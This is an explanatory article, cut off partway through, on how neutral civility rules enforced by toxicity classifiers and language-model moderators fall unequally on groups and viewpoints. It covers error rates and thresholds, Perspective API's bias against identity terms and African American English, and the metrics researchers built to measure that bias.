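# Neutral civility rules in automated moderation and their unequal effects on groups and viewpoints

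## What a neutral civility rule is and how software enforces it

A civility rule forbids users of an online service from writing rude, insulting, hateful or threatening things. It is formally neutral when its wording names no group or opinion and applies to everyone. Such a rule can still have a disparate impact, meaning that it burdens one group markedly more than others. It can also have a viewpoint effect, meaning that it removes, hides or discourages more speech on one side of a question than on another, whatever the rule's purpose.

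Nextdoor, an American social network for neighbourhoods, has an ordinary civility rule headed "Be respectful to your neighbors". It requires that "conversations must remain civil" (*California Terms of Service Report*, 2023). Users may disagree respectfully, but they may not attack, belittle, insult, harass, threaten or swear at other people or their views. The rule does not mention any race, religion or party. (A separate Nextdoor policy on discrimination is more specific, and even bans calling non-citizens "illegals".) Similarly, Bluesky may restrict accounts that persistently use "hostile or inflammatory language" to make the platform unwelcoming (*Community Guidelines*, 2025).

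Neutral civility rules mostly target incivility, a rude, angry or disrespectful manner of speaking. This differs from hostility to a group's equal standing, since a person can politely argue that a minority should lose the vote or swear affectionately at an old friend.

Platforms have good reasons to want such rules. Abuse drives people out of discussions, though over-restrictive moderation can also send them elsewhere (Binns, Veale and colleagues, 2017, *Like trainer, like bot?*). *A Critical Reflection on the Use of Toxicity Detection Algorithms* (Warner, Strohmayer and colleagues, 2024) cites research linking online abuse to depression, anxiety and suicidal thoughts in its victims. It also cites a survey by the British regulator Ofcom in which 68% of internet users aged 13 and over had encountered at least one potential online harm in the previous four weeks. Hateful, offensive or discriminatory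 content was the most common type, but the 68% covers every type of harm, so it overstates exposure to abuse alone. When a forum has no civility rule, the people who leave tend to be those under attack.

### From the written rule to the removed post

Suppose someone comments on a proposal to close a street to cars: "This is a damn stupid plan and you know it." The rule forbids swearing at people's views but permits disagreement, so it does not quite settle whether the comment is allowed. *Policy-as-Prompt* (Palla, Redondo García and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the streaming company Spotify, describes the usual way of deciding such cases. Policy staff turn the rule into detailed guidelines for annotators, the annotators label a large set of example texts, and engineers train a model on the labels and choose a cut-off for its predictions.

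The instructions for annotators who rate toxicity, the quantity that many moderation classifiers score, can be short. Binns and colleagues used some 100,000 Wikipedia comments, each rated by ten crowd workers on a five-step scale from "very toxic" to "very healthy". A "toxic" comment was one that was rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and somewhat likely to make the rater leave a discussion. Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online*, which describes Google's widely used scoring service, defines toxicity in nearly the same words. The definition depends on the reader's reaction, which varies from person to person. *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (2021) found some form of disagreement among raters on 85% of comments. In the Wikipedia data, women gave slightly lower toxicity scores than men on average and agreed with one another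 less. A common way to handle disagreement is to combine the votes into a single number, the fraction of raters who called the comment toxic. If six raters in ten did, its label is 0.6.

Engineers use these labels to train a classifier, a program that gives a text a score or a label such as "toxic". OpenAI notes in *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) that a traditional classifier "never actually sees the safety policy". It learns whatever the texts labelled as violations have in common. The score of the comment about the street therefore depends on how strangers rated other comments containing "damn" and "stupid". Binns and colleagues conclude that no classifier can be neutral, since each one applies its raters' norms to later speech.

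Suppose the comment scores 0.83. The system flags, hides or removes a text if its score is above a set threshold. Coral Project's *Toxic Comments*, the documentation of a comment system built on Perspective, gives a default threshold of 0.8. Above that, the writer gets a warning and a chance to edit. If the new version still scores too high, the software holds it for a human moderator. If the commenter deletes "damn", the score might fall below 0.8, and the comment would then be posted. Warnings of this kind change what people write. Warner and colleagues report that when Twitter tried one, users deleted 9% of the offensive tweets and revised 22%. Counts of removals don't include those tweets, although the rule affected them.

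Perspective's makers advised against moderating by score alone because, according to the project's research site, Conversation AI, "the models make too many errors". On Nextdoor, software and users flag content, and volunteer moderators vote on whether it breaks the guidelines. If a post is hidden, Nextdoor sends its writer a notice naming the guideline, and the writer can appeal by resubmitting the post, edited or not. Appeals correct mistakes only if someone reviews them. In its 2026 series on automated moderation, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, cites researchers in the Arabic-speaking region who report that ways to seek a remedy there have almost disappeared.

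### Language models as moderators

A language-model moderator is a large language model, general or purpose-built, that judges whether a text breaks a rule. In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025), the model receives a task instruction, the policy and the content, and outputs the probability that the content violates the policy. A platform can still set a threshold on that probability, but it no longer needs a new set of labelled examples for each rule, and it can change a rule by editing its wording.

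Prompts are convenient, but they lack the redundancy of a large labelled dataset, in which one annotator's misreading has little effect among thousands of other labels. Palla and colleagues warn that swapping paragraphs for bullet points, or changing the punctuation, can alter the model's decisions. Neumann, Turk and colleagues (2026) add in *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* that the model developer's own instructions take priority over a moderation prompt. They also worry that volunteers who now argue over hard cases and revise their communities' norms as they go may stop doing so if a model handles those cases.

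Human raters still influence automated moderation. OpenAI trained its internal moderation model by rewarding it for matching experts' judgements, so the experts' norms enter earlier, during training, where outsiders have more trouble finding them.

Neumann and colleagues describe trained classifiers as the first line of moderation on almost all major platforms, with language models not yet widely deployed on their own. Cost is one reason. OpenAI uses small, fast classifiers to select content for its larger model to examine, and concedes that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still do better. But Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, is moving to language models. According to heise's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026), which relays a Financial Times story, they have replaced half of all human review requests, and Meta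 plans for them to handle nine in ten moderation tasks for some types of content by the end of 2026. In Meta's internal tests, the models reportedly made 13% fewer errors than human reviewers. Critics inside the company said that the models were blocking harmless posts and that Meta lacked adequate measures of their performance. Meta rejects these criticisms.

Changing the model or threshold used to enforce a rule changes which posts are removed, even if the rule's wording stays the same. Meta can therefore remove different posts while keeping its promise in *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) to change only how it enforces its rules, not the rules themselves. The co-chairs of Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's moderation decisions, see real promise in the change, including fewer wrongful removals. But in *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation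 At Scale*, Aswad, Carozza and colleagues ask Meta to publish test results showing how the models perform across cultures and conflict zones.

### Why one group may lose more posts than another

If a platform removes twice as many posts by one group as by another of the same size, there are three possible reasons, and the count alone does not show which apply. More than one can apply at once.

*Unequal error* means that the system flags one group's acceptable posts more often than another's. For example, a classifier might score a harmless remark as rude because it is in African American English, a rule-governed variety of English that many Black Americans speak.

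*Unequal burden* means that moderators apply the rule correctly, but the rule forbids a way of speaking that one group uses or needs more than others do. For example, a blanket ban on slurs also forbids reclaimed slurs, which members of the targeted group use to express pride or fellowship.

*Unequal conduct* means that one group breaks the rule more often, as when one football club's fans send referees more threats than another's.

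Better training data may fix unequal error, but fixing unequal burden would require changing the rule itself. Unequal conduct may need no remedy. The same removal can fall into different categories depending on how the policy is worded. Removing a reclaimed slur is an error if the rule makes an exception for reclaimed slurs; otherwise the removal is correct and the loss counts as a burden.

### Error rates and thresholds

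Researchers usually look for unequal error with two rates. The false positive rate is the share of acceptable posts that the system wrongly flags. The false negative rate is the share of rule-breaking posts that it misses. Calculating either rate requires someone to decide which posts were acceptable, so the raters' norms also affect the measured error.

Companies tend to publish a different figure. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts "enforcement precision" at about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram. Precision is the share of removals that were correct, according to Meta's definition as quoted by Social Media Today, a trade publication, so roughly nine in every hundred Facebook removals were mistakes. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) state that wrongful removals came to less than 0.1% of all content in one quarter of 2025. Both figures can be true because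 nearly everything people post is acceptable and stays up, which also means the false positive rate is close to the smaller number. Both figures are global averages, which can look excellent even when one group's posts are wrongly removed several times as often as another's.

Raising the threshold lowers the false positive rate and raises the false negative rate. It also has an odd effect on comparisons between groups. Suppose groups A and B each write 10,000 acceptable posts.

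| Threshold | A: wrongly flagged | B: wrongly flagged | Total | Ratio, B to A | Gap between the rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 100 (1%) | 200 (2%) | 300 | 2 | 1 percentage point |
| 0.9 | 20 (0.2%) | 60 (0.6%) | 80 | 3 | 0.4 percentage points |

The higher threshold spares group B 140 wrongful flags and group A 80. B is clearly better off, and the gap between the two groups' rates of wrongful flags, in percentage points, has shrunk by more than half. But B's rate has gone from twice A's to three times A's, and B's share of all wrongful flags has risen from two thirds to three quarters. Inequality has therefore fallen when measured by the gap, but grown when measured by the ratio or by B's share.

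Scanlan (2014) states in *Race and Mortality Revisited* that the rarer an outcome is, the larger the relative difference between groups in experiencing it tends to be. Schield, in *Statistical Literacy*, gives an example close to civility rules. In Minnesota, a third of school exclusions were for minor incidents such as talking back, eye rolling or swearing. After the St. Paul schools narrowed the list of behaviours that led to suspension, suspension rates fell for both Black and white pupils, but the ratio between the two rates rose from 6.2 to 7.6.

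*The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) used census data to simulate a screening system that flagged anyone who matched enough attributes on a list. When three matches triggered an alert, the most exposed group's false alert rate was 4 times that of the least exposed group. Raising the threshold to seven matches increased that ratio to 107, but reduced the gap between the two rates from about 53 percentage points to about 8. A ratio alone is therefore weak evidence about whether changing the threshold helped anyone.

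Moving the threshold may not remove the inequality either. *How AI Fails* (2025) compared a toxicity model's false positive rates on posts in African American English and standard American English, and concluded that the African American English posts would fare worse at any threshold.

A gap in false positive rates does not prove that the classifier misreads one group's language. *Fairness in machine learning* (2020) explains why with COMPAS, a tool that scores American defendants on their risk of rearrest. If a given score means the same likelihood of rearrest for everyone and courts use one threshold, the group with the higher rearrest rate will also have the higher false positive rate. Equalising the groups' false positive rates would then require a different threshold for each group. Similarly, in moderation, a group that writes more rule-breaking posts will usually also write more borderline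 acceptable ones, which attract false flags, so a difference in conduct can produce the gap.

One way around this is to keep the sentence the same and change only the group it mentions. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026) did this with several language models. One of them, GLM, wrongly flagged 10.4% of the non-hateful statements about Black people in an ordinary test set, against at most 3.6% for any other group. On matched sentences, the excess shrank to 3.6 percentage points, with an uncertainty range from 0.2 to 7.8. Much of the original gap arose because eight of GLM's thirteen false positives about Black people were reclaimed slurs, which the test included only for some groups. Matching makes the comparison cleaner, but it leaves out speech that has no counterpart in other groups, which may be the speech a civility rule restricts most.

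Using one threshold for everyone is therefore a different aim from equalising error rates. A single threshold fits process neutrality, which means applying the same rule and procedure to everyone, whatever the results. Equalising error rates fits outcome neutrality, which means designing rules so that they do not burden one group or viewpoint more than others.

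## Perspective API and comments that name an identity

One of the best-documented cases of unequal error involves Perspective API, a comment-scoring service that Google released in 2017. Early versions gave high toxicity scores to harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man". Its developers had the training data, so they could trace the cause, test a remedy and publish the results.

### The definition and the annotators' instructions

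Jigsaw, a Google unit that works on harassment, censorship and extremism, built Perspective with Google's Counter Abuse Technology team. Rieder and Skop (2021), in *The fabrics of machine moderation*, trace the project to a meeting with women targeted by Gamergate, a harassment campaign in video gaming. The developers cited a Pew survey in which 27% of American internet users had decided not to post something after seeing someone harassed. They also made "topic neutrality" one of the project's values, reasoning that people can discuss controversial subjects in good faith.

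Under the public definition, a toxic comment must be both rude and likely to drive people away, but annotators could label a comment toxic if it was rude "or otherwise somewhat likely to make a user leave a discussion". Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, point out that the classifier therefore learned from labels that did not match the definition its users read. Under the annotators' instructions, a crude joke that would drive nobody away can count as toxic, and so can a courteous comment on a subject that some readers cannot stand. Annotators gave one overall toxicity rating, so the labels do not show which condition they had in mind.

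Hartmann and colleagues also doubt the premise that toxic comments make people leave. They cite an experiment in which removing toxic posts from social media feeds reduced the time people spent on them. The same comment may repel some readers and hold the attention of others.

The annotators rated each comment without seeing the conversation around it. The finished service was free. According to VentureBeat's *Jigsaw's AI-powered toxic language detector is now processing 500 million requests daily*, its users included the New York Times, Vox Media and the comment platforms OpenWeb and Disqus. Hartmann and colleagues date the figure of 500 million daily requests to 2021 and describe it as the service's peak. At that scale, an error in the model could affect comments on many websites.

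### Why "I am a gay man" scored as toxic

Users found the problem in the first year. A 2017 report by the technology site Engadget, kept in the AI Incident Database, found that "I am a gay black woman" scored 87% for toxicity, while phrases like "I am a man" scored lowest. Slides by a Jigsaw engineer for Conversation AI, the team behind Perspective, list other false positives from a model trained without any correction. "The Gay and Lesbian Film Festival starts today" scored 0.82, above the default warning threshold of 0.8 in Coral's comment system. "A Muslim is someone who follows or practices Islam" scored 0.46.

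The model had done well in Jigsaw's tests before release. Google's *Pinpointing the Bias*, a lesson for software developers, reports that the team had also audited the annotators' labels for accuracy. The main problem was how often certain words appeared in toxic comments, rather than the labels. *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, by Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017), identified this cause. The five authors, all at Jigsaw, studied a classifier trained on 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's talk pages, where editors discuss articles, and counted how often 51 identity terms occurred.

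| Term | Share of toxic comments containing it | Share of all comments containing it | Share of comments with the term that were toxic (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| gay | 3% | 0.5% | 58% |
| queer | 0.3% | 0.06% | 48% |
| homosexual | 0.8% | 0.2% | 38% |
| lesbian | 0.1% | 0.04% | 24% |
| muslim | 0.2% | 0.1% | 19% |
| white | 0.9% | 0.7% | 12% |
| black | 0.7% | 0.6% | 11% |
| heterosexual | 0.02% | 0.03% | 6% |

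The last column is calculated from the first two, assuming that 9.6% of all comments were toxic, as in the study's test set. The classifier made its mistake because a comment containing "gay" was about six times as likely to be toxic as an average comment, so treating the word itself as a sign of toxicity gave the right answer more often than not. Toxic comments also tended to be short, which made the mistake worse for short comments like "I am a gay man."

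By the same arithmetic, only about 160 of the 31,866 comments in the study's general test set would have contained "gay", and fewer than 70 of those would have been harmless. A classifier could get all the harmless ones wrong with almost no effect on its overall result, which is probably why an ordinary test missed the problem.

Names such as "DeShawn" also received higher scores, but for a different reason. The Perspective team blamed the way its model handled words missing from its vocabulary, according to *You weren’t supposed to actually implement it, Google*, a critical post on the blog of ConceptNet, a project that maps the meanings of words. The post's rebuttal is that all the typical names of white Americans were in the vocabulary.

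### Testing with templates, and adding harmless examples

Dixon and colleagues wrote template sentences with a gap for an identity term to isolate the term's effect. Some were harmless, such as "I am a [term] person, ask me anything", and others were hostile, such as "I hate all [term]". Filling the gaps produced 77,000 sentences, half of them toxic. Because every term went into the same sentences, any difference in scores between terms had to come from the terms themselves.

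To reduce the bias, Dixon and colleagues gave the classifier more harmless examples of the affected words. They took passages containing those words from Wikipedia articles, which they assumed would be civil. They checked 1,000 passages by hand, and 99.5% were harmless. For each term, they added enough passages to bring its share of toxic examples down to the average for all comments of similar length. They added 4,620 passages in total, less than 4% of the original data.

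They then compared the original classifier with the corrected one and with a control that had received 4,620 randomly chosen passages. They trained each version ten times because results vary between runs. One of their measures was the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen toxic comment scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. A perfect classifier has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. They also chose a threshold, calculated how far each term's false positive rate lay from the overall rate, and added up the differences, then did the same for false negatives.

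| Measure | Original | Control | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC on ordinary Wikipedia comments | 0.960 | 0.957 | 0.959 |
| AUC on template sentences | 0.952 | 0.946 | 0.960 |
| Summed differences in false positive rates | 74.13 | 77.72 | 52.94 |
| Summed differences in false negative rates | 36.73 | 36.91 | 30.73 |

The correction reduced the false positive differences by 29% and cost almost nothing in general accuracy. The control did slightly worse than the original, so the gain came from the choice of passages rather than from the extra data. Still, more than two thirds of the measured inequality remained. (The sums are larger than 50-odd terms could produce in one model, so they apparently cover all ten training runs.)

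The test has two limits that matter for civility rules. First, it concerns the people a comment mentions, but a disparate impact falls on the people who write comments. Gay users presumably write "I am a gay man" more often than others do, but Dixon and colleagues had no information about who wrote the comments, so they could not measure the burden on gay users. Second, the test covers only the terms on its list. Rieder and Skop note that the list included ethnicity, sexual orientation, age and disability but had no markers of social class. A later word list, described in *TIDE* (2023), has 15,123 identity terms.

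Dixon and colleagues also distinguish a biased score from an unfair result, because the result depends on what a website does with the score. If a site removes every comment above a threshold, people who write about gay life have harmless comments removed. If moderators instead review every comment before publication and start with the highest scores, harmless comments containing "gay" may appear sooner than others, and the same bias would favour their writers.

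### Three measures based on ranking

The 2017 study also introduced pinned AUC, a measure calculated on a half-and-half mixture of comments with a given term and comments in general. Jigsaw's researchers soon found that pinned AUC can change even when the classifier does not. In *Limitations of Pinned AUC for Measuring Unintended Bias* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019), they deleted half of the harmless sentences containing "gay" from the template test, and the pinned AUC for "gay" rose from 0.87 to 0.91, as if some of the bias had gone. This happens because pinned AUC averages four kinds of comparison, and their weights depend on the mix of toxic and harmless comments. Real comments are rarely balanced across groups, so the measure could mislead on almost any real dataset.

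The solution was to report the comparisons separately. Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019), in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*, divide comments into a subgroup, which mentions a given identity, and a background, which is everything else. If *s* is the score, each measure is a probability:

- Subgroup AUC = P(*s* of a toxic subgroup comment > *s* of a harmless subgroup comment)
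- Background-positive, subgroup-negative (BPSN) AUC = P(*s* of a toxic background comment > *s* of a harmless subgroup comment)
- Background-negative, subgroup-positive (BNSP) AUC = P(*s* of a toxic subgroup comment > *s* of a harmless background comment)

"Positive" here means toxic. A low subgroup AUC means that the classifier is poor at separating toxic from harmless comments that mention the group. A low BPSN AUC means that harmless comments that mention the group often score higher for toxicity than toxic comments that don't, which leads to false positives. A low BNSP AUC means that toxic comments that mention the group often score lower than harmless comments that don't, so moderators are likely to miss them.

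An invented example with eight comments shows how they work:

| | Scores of harmless comments | Scores of toxic comments |
|---|---|---|
| Background | 0.10, 0.30 | 0.60, 0.80 |
| Comments mentioning gay people | 0.50, 0.70 | 0.85, 0.95 |

Within the subgroup, both toxic comments score higher than both harmless ones, so the subgroup AUC is 1. The BNSP AUC is also 1, since the toxic subgroup comments (0.85 and 0.95) both score higher than the harmless background comments (0.10 and 0.30). One of the four pairs compared for the BPSN AUC is in the wrong order, because a harmless comment about gay people scores 0.70 while a toxic background comment scores 0.60. The BPSN AUC is therefore 0.75, and only this measure shows the problem.

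The number of harmless comments a website will flag depends on its threshold, so none of these figures indicates it. At a threshold of 0.75, the classifier in the example flags no harmless comments. At 0.65 it flags one of the two harmless comments about gay people, and at 0.45 it flags both. It flags no harmless background comments at any of these thresholds, and the BPSN AUC is 0.75 at all three.

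A site can treat groups very unequally even when all three measures are perfect. If the harmless comment that scored 0.70 had scored 0.55 instead, all three measures would equal 1, yet a site with a threshold of 0.45 would still flag every harmless comment about gay people and no other harmless comment. Borkan and colleagues chose measures without a threshold because websites use different ones, and some only sort comments by score. They acknowledge that good rankings do not guarantee equal results at every threshold.

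They added the average equality gap to detect score shifts too small to disturb the ranking. It compares subgroup and background comments of the same kind, such as harmless with harmless. For harmless comments, the gap is one half minus the probability that a background comment scores higher than a subgroup comment. It ranges from −0.5 to 0.5, and zero means that neither group tends to score higher. In their simulation of a small upward shift, the three AUCs were 0.99 or higher, but the gap was 0.42.

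Jigsaw's progress looks very different depending on which of the two kinds of measure is used. Borkan and colleagues ran the template sentences through the first version of Perspective's toxicity model and the sixth, which was trained with extra harmless examples.

| Term | BPSN AUC, version 1 | BPSN AUC, version 6 | Gap for harmless sentences, version 1 | Gap for harmless sentences, version 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
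| homosexual | 0.43 | 0.91 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| gay | 0.57 | 0.84 | 0.48 | 0.47 |
| lesbian | 0.67 | 0.98 | 0.47 | 0.41 |
| transgender | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.41 | 0.32 |

In version 1, a harmless sentence containing "homosexual" scored higher than a hostile sentence about another group more than half the time. Version 6 usually scored the hostile sentence higher. But a gap of 0.47 for "gay" means harmless sentences with that word still scored higher than other harmless sentences about 97% of the time. A website with a high threshold would have seen a large improvement, while one with a low threshold might have noticed little change.

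### Real comments and a public competition

Template sentences are simpler than what people write in an argument, so Borkan and colleagues also assembled 1.8 million real comments from Civil Comments, a commenting platform that closed in 2017. Annotators rated every comment for toxicity. For about 450,000 of them, they also marked which identities the comment mentioned, including indirect mentions such as "same-sex marriage" that a word list would miss. Overall, 8% of the comments were rated toxic, compared with 15% of those that mentioned men, 21% of those that mentioned transgender people and 28% of those that mentioned gay and lesbian people.

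Both versions of Perspective did worse on these comments than on the templates. The additional examples had improved the scores of short comments, where the bias had been worst, but made much less difference across comments of all lengths. Comments mentioning Black or Asian people did not improve, and Jigsaw had added no harmless examples for those groups. The added examples seem to have helped where Jigsaw used them, but not much elsewhere.

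Unlike the template test, a test on real comments depends on the annotators' norms, and Borkan and colleagues say they assume the labels are reliable. That assumption looks weaker given later work listed in Jigsaw's *Research*, which found that annotators' own identities affected how they rated comments about identity.

In April 2019, Jigsaw used the Civil Comments data for a public competition on Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning contests. Entrants had to detect toxicity while keeping bias low for nine identities: male, female, gay or lesbian, Christian, Jewish, Muslim, Black, white, and people with mental illness. Transgender people were not included. Only about 2,500 comments mentioned them, but the share of those comments that were toxic was among the highest for any identity.

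A quarter of each entry's result came from its overall AUC, and another quarter came from each of the three bias measures. To combine a measure's nine values, *m*₁ to *m*₉, Jigsaw used a power mean, which gives extra weight to the worst ones:

M = ((*m*₁⁻⁵ + … + *m*₉⁻⁵) / 9)^(−1/5)

If a classifier scored 0.95 for eight identities and 0.60 for the ninth, the ordinary average would be 0.91, but the power mean would be 0.83, so an entrant could not easily make up for a low score on one identity with high scores on the rest.

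More than 3,000 teams took part. The winners used BERT, a type of language model that interprets each word in context. In training, they gave extra weight to comments that mentioned identities. Every part of the score was an AUC, which measures how well a model ranks toxic comments above non-toxic ones, so entrants had no reason to equalise false positives at any particular threshold.

In a student project on the same comments, *Reading Between the Demographic Lines*, Reichert, Qiu and Bayrooti (2020) trained several classifiers and found false positive rates two to three times as high for comments that mentioned an identity as for those that did not. They then rebalanced the training data so that half the comments were toxic and half mentioned an identity. In one model, the false positive rate rose from 4% to 24% for comments mentioning an identity and from 2% to 20% for the rest. The ratio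 between the two rates fell from 2 to 1.2, but the gap doubled from 2 to 4 percentage points. The model also wrongly flagged far more harmless comments of both kinds, probably because half the comments in its new training data were toxic.

### Silent changes and unexplained bias

By 2026, Perspective had become a standard research tool. Hartmann and colleagues found 241 papers that used or studied it. In 140 of them, researchers relied on its scores to measure online debate, evaluate language models or filter the text used to train them. Hartmann and colleagues conclude that it was never fit for such a central role.

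One objection is that Perspective scored each text in isolation, without information about the speaker, the target or the previous comment. It also read only the first 501 characters. A comment that quotes abuse in order to condemn it can therefore look much like the abuse. VentureBeat reports a test by researchers at Oxford and other institutions in which Perspective correctly classified only 15.6% to 18.4% of such comments. However, Jigsaw's own researchers found that supplying the previous comment to classifiers did not make them more accurate, although seeing it sometimes changed people's judgements.

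The scores are also easy to misread. *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* found that only half of its participants agreed that a comment was toxic when Perspective scored it 0.9, although that score looks like a 90% chance that a reader would call it toxic. Hartmann and colleagues explain that Jigsaw had scaled the scores to a dataset in which half the comments were toxic, a far higher share than in most discussions.

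Those scores also changed over time, often without notice. In February 2023, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues rescored about 100,000 text fragments that other researchers had scored by September 2020 (*On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, 2023). About 10,000 fragments had moved from above 0.5 to below it, while 232 had moved the other way. The paper reports a 49% fall in toxic fragments, but its counts of 21,744 before and 11,676 after give 46%. Jigsaw had an announcement list but warned that it could not notify users of every update.

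A website that kept the same threshold could therefore have flagged a very different set of comments in 2023 than in 2020. The three AUC measures might not reflect this change, because they would stay the same if every score fell but the order did not change.

The updates may well have reduced bias, which was one reason for retraining. But outside researchers had no version number to report with their results, so they could not easily tell whether two studies disagreed because of their methods or because the model had changed.

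Outsiders also had trouble explaining the biases they found. Jigsaw had explained the high toxicity score for "I am a gay man" by counting words in the training data, adding examples and retraining the model. Independent researchers could do this with the public Wikipedia comments but not with Perspective, because Jigsaw did not disclose all its training data or who had annotated it. They could show, for instance, that Perspective gave higher scores to African American English, but they could not determine whether the cause was the choice of annotators, their instructions or the texts they rated, each of which would need a different remedy.

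Hartmann and colleagues, who also criticize Perspective, caution that its number of known faults does not show that it was worse than closed competitors, for which comparable evidence does not exist. Jigsaw gave critics unusually good material by publishing training data, descriptions of its models and evidence of its own failures. Anyone could also send Perspective sentences and compare the scores, which is how users discovered the problem in 2017.

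Perspective API's last day of service will be 31 December 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Jigsaw cites advances in AI and lower demand for a standalone tool, and it offers no direct help with moving to a replacement. Hartmann and colleagues have asked Jigsaw to release its models and annotation guidelines.

An archive holds Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets, collected between May and August 2026. It covers the Civil Comments data and a large set of the template sentences from the 2017 study, so researchers will still be able to check how the service scored "I am a gay man" in its final year. They will not be able to test new sentences or identity terms that the archive doesn't include.

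## Toxicity scores for African American English

Jigsaw's tests with sentences like "I am a gay man" varied which people a comment mentions. Dialect reveals more about a comment's writer, because it can appear in a post on any subject.

African American English has its own grammar. An unchanging "be" describes something that happens regularly ("I be tripping"), and "done" marks a finished action ("I done laughed so hard"). Speakers can also leave out "is", as in "She at the library studying". None of these features is rude. The dialect's speakers include some people who aren't Black, but not all Black Americans.

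Some expressions in African American English look rude to outsiders. "His ass" can simply mean "him", but Sap, Card and colleagues report in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2019) that Perspective API gave "I saw his ass yesterday" a toxicity score of 95% and "I saw him yesterday" 6%. One hand-picked pair is weak evidence that classifiers penalise the dialect in general. To test that, researchers have to identify the dialect in very large numbers of posts.

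### Inferring dialect from a tweet

Twitter users rarely state their race, so most of this research relies on an estimator from *Demographic Dialectal Variation in Social Media*, by Blodgett, Green and O'Connor (2016). They started with 59.2 million American tweets from 2013 with location data. For each tweet, they looked up the racial make-up of the surrounding census area, typically home to 600 to 3,000 people. They averaged these figures over each user's tweets to get the white, Black, Hispanic and Asian shares of the places where that user tweeted.

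Their model assigns every word in a tweet to one of the four groups and keeps revising the assignments. At each step, the probability that it assigns a word to a group is proportional to:

(frequency of the word in that group's language) × (number of the tweet's other words assigned to the group + 10 × the group's share of the author's areas)

The value of 10 gives the tweet author's location the weight of ten words, about the length of an average tweet in the collection. A tweet in standard English from a mostly Black neighbourhood can therefore get a low dialect score. When a tweet has no location, researchers use only its words.

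The results fit what linguists already knew. "Iont", a spelling of "I don't", was 931 times as probable in the language the model linked to Black neighbourhoods as in the other groups' language. "Be" used for habitual actions was 12 times as common in Black-aligned tweets as in white-aligned ones. But Blodgett and colleagues call an author's census figures only a "rough proxy" for who the author is, and *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* (2022) warns that recognising dialect from writing is difficult and disputed.

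The estimator's reliance on vocabulary is a particular problem for research on moderation. If a swearword is more common in tweets from Black neighbourhoods, using it raises both a tweet's dialect score and its toxicity score. The two scores will then correlate even if the toxicity classifier ignores grammar.

### From biased labels to unequal errors

Sap and colleagues applied the estimator to two widely used sets of tweets that crowd workers had labelled. The workers labelled each tweet in the smaller set, of about 25,000, as "hate speech", "offensive" or neither. They labelled each tweet in the larger set, of about 100,000, as "hateful", "abusive", "spam" or none of these.

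The correlation between dialect and the label "offensive" was 0.42, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. For "abusive" it was 0.35. For "hate speech" in the smaller set it was slightly negative, so the workers who labelled that set associated the dialect with crudeness rather than with hatred. To check whether any single word was responsible, Sap and colleagues recalculated the correlations without the tweets containing each word in turn. All the correlations remained except a weaker one with "hateful" in the larger set, which depended mostly on the n-word. This check doesn't rule out the combined effect of several swearwords.

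They then trained a classifier on each set and compared its errors on tweets in African American English and in white-aligned English, their term for language the estimator links to white neighbourhoods.

| Training data | Error | African American English | White-aligned English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller set | Called "offensive" when the label was something else | 46.3% | 9.0% |
| Smaller set | Called harmless when the label was "offensive" or "hate speech" | 1.1% | 7.9% |
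| Larger set | Called "abusive" when the label was something else | 26.0% | 4.5% |
| Larger set | Called harmless when the label was "abusive", "hateful" or "spam" | 4.2% | 30.5% |

The inequality ran in both directions. The classifiers wrongly flagged more tweets in African American English and missed more bad ones in white-aligned English.

The first classifier was more accurate overall on the dialect (94.3%) than on white-aligned English (87.5%), despite a 46.3% false positive rate on the dialect. This combination is possible only if at most about one in eight of the dialect tweets in the test had a label other than "offensive". The smaller set came from a Twitter search for terms on a list of hate speech, which brought in many dialect tweets containing swearwords. A classifier trained on such a sample has very few examples of ordinary conversation in the dialect to learn from.

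Sap and colleagues then ran the classifiers on tweets from outside the two sets. In Blodgett and colleagues' collection, the first classifier gave dialect tweets an average probability of 38.7% of being offensive, against 18.5% for white-aligned tweets. In a collection of 5.4 million tweets from survey participants who had stated their race, the averages were 20.0% for Black authors and 13.5% for white authors. The ratio was 2.1 in the first collection and 1.5 in the second, presumably because many Black authors tweet mostly in standard English.

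The survey data do not depend on the estimator, so the estimator alone cannot explain the inequality. But nobody had checked which of these tweets were acceptable. Sap and colleagues assumed that the average tweet is no more toxic in one dialect than in the other.

Perspective's scores also correlated with dialect, at 0.31 in the smaller labelled set and 0.45 in the larger, but only 0.06 in a random sample of Blodgett and colleagues' tweets. In the survey data, the correlation between the scores and the author being Black was 0.04. The last two correlations may be low partly because dialect tweets or Black authors made up a small share of those samples. Still, the labelled sets, being full of abuse, probably exaggerate how much dialect affected Perspective's scores in everyday use.

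### Telling annotators about the dialect

To see whether the labels could be improved, Sap and colleagues asked new crowd workers to rate 1,351 tweets. One group saw only the text, another saw the text and its likely dialect, and a third saw the text and the author's likely race. The table shows how often the workers answered "yes" for tweets in African American English.

| Question | Text only | Told the dialect | Told the likely race |
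|---|---|---|---|
| Could this be offensive to anyone? | 42.5% | 33.1% | 30.1% |
| Is this offensive to you? | 26.9% | 23.2% | 18.0% |

All the differences from the text-only group were statistically significant except the effect of dialect on what raters found offensive themselves.

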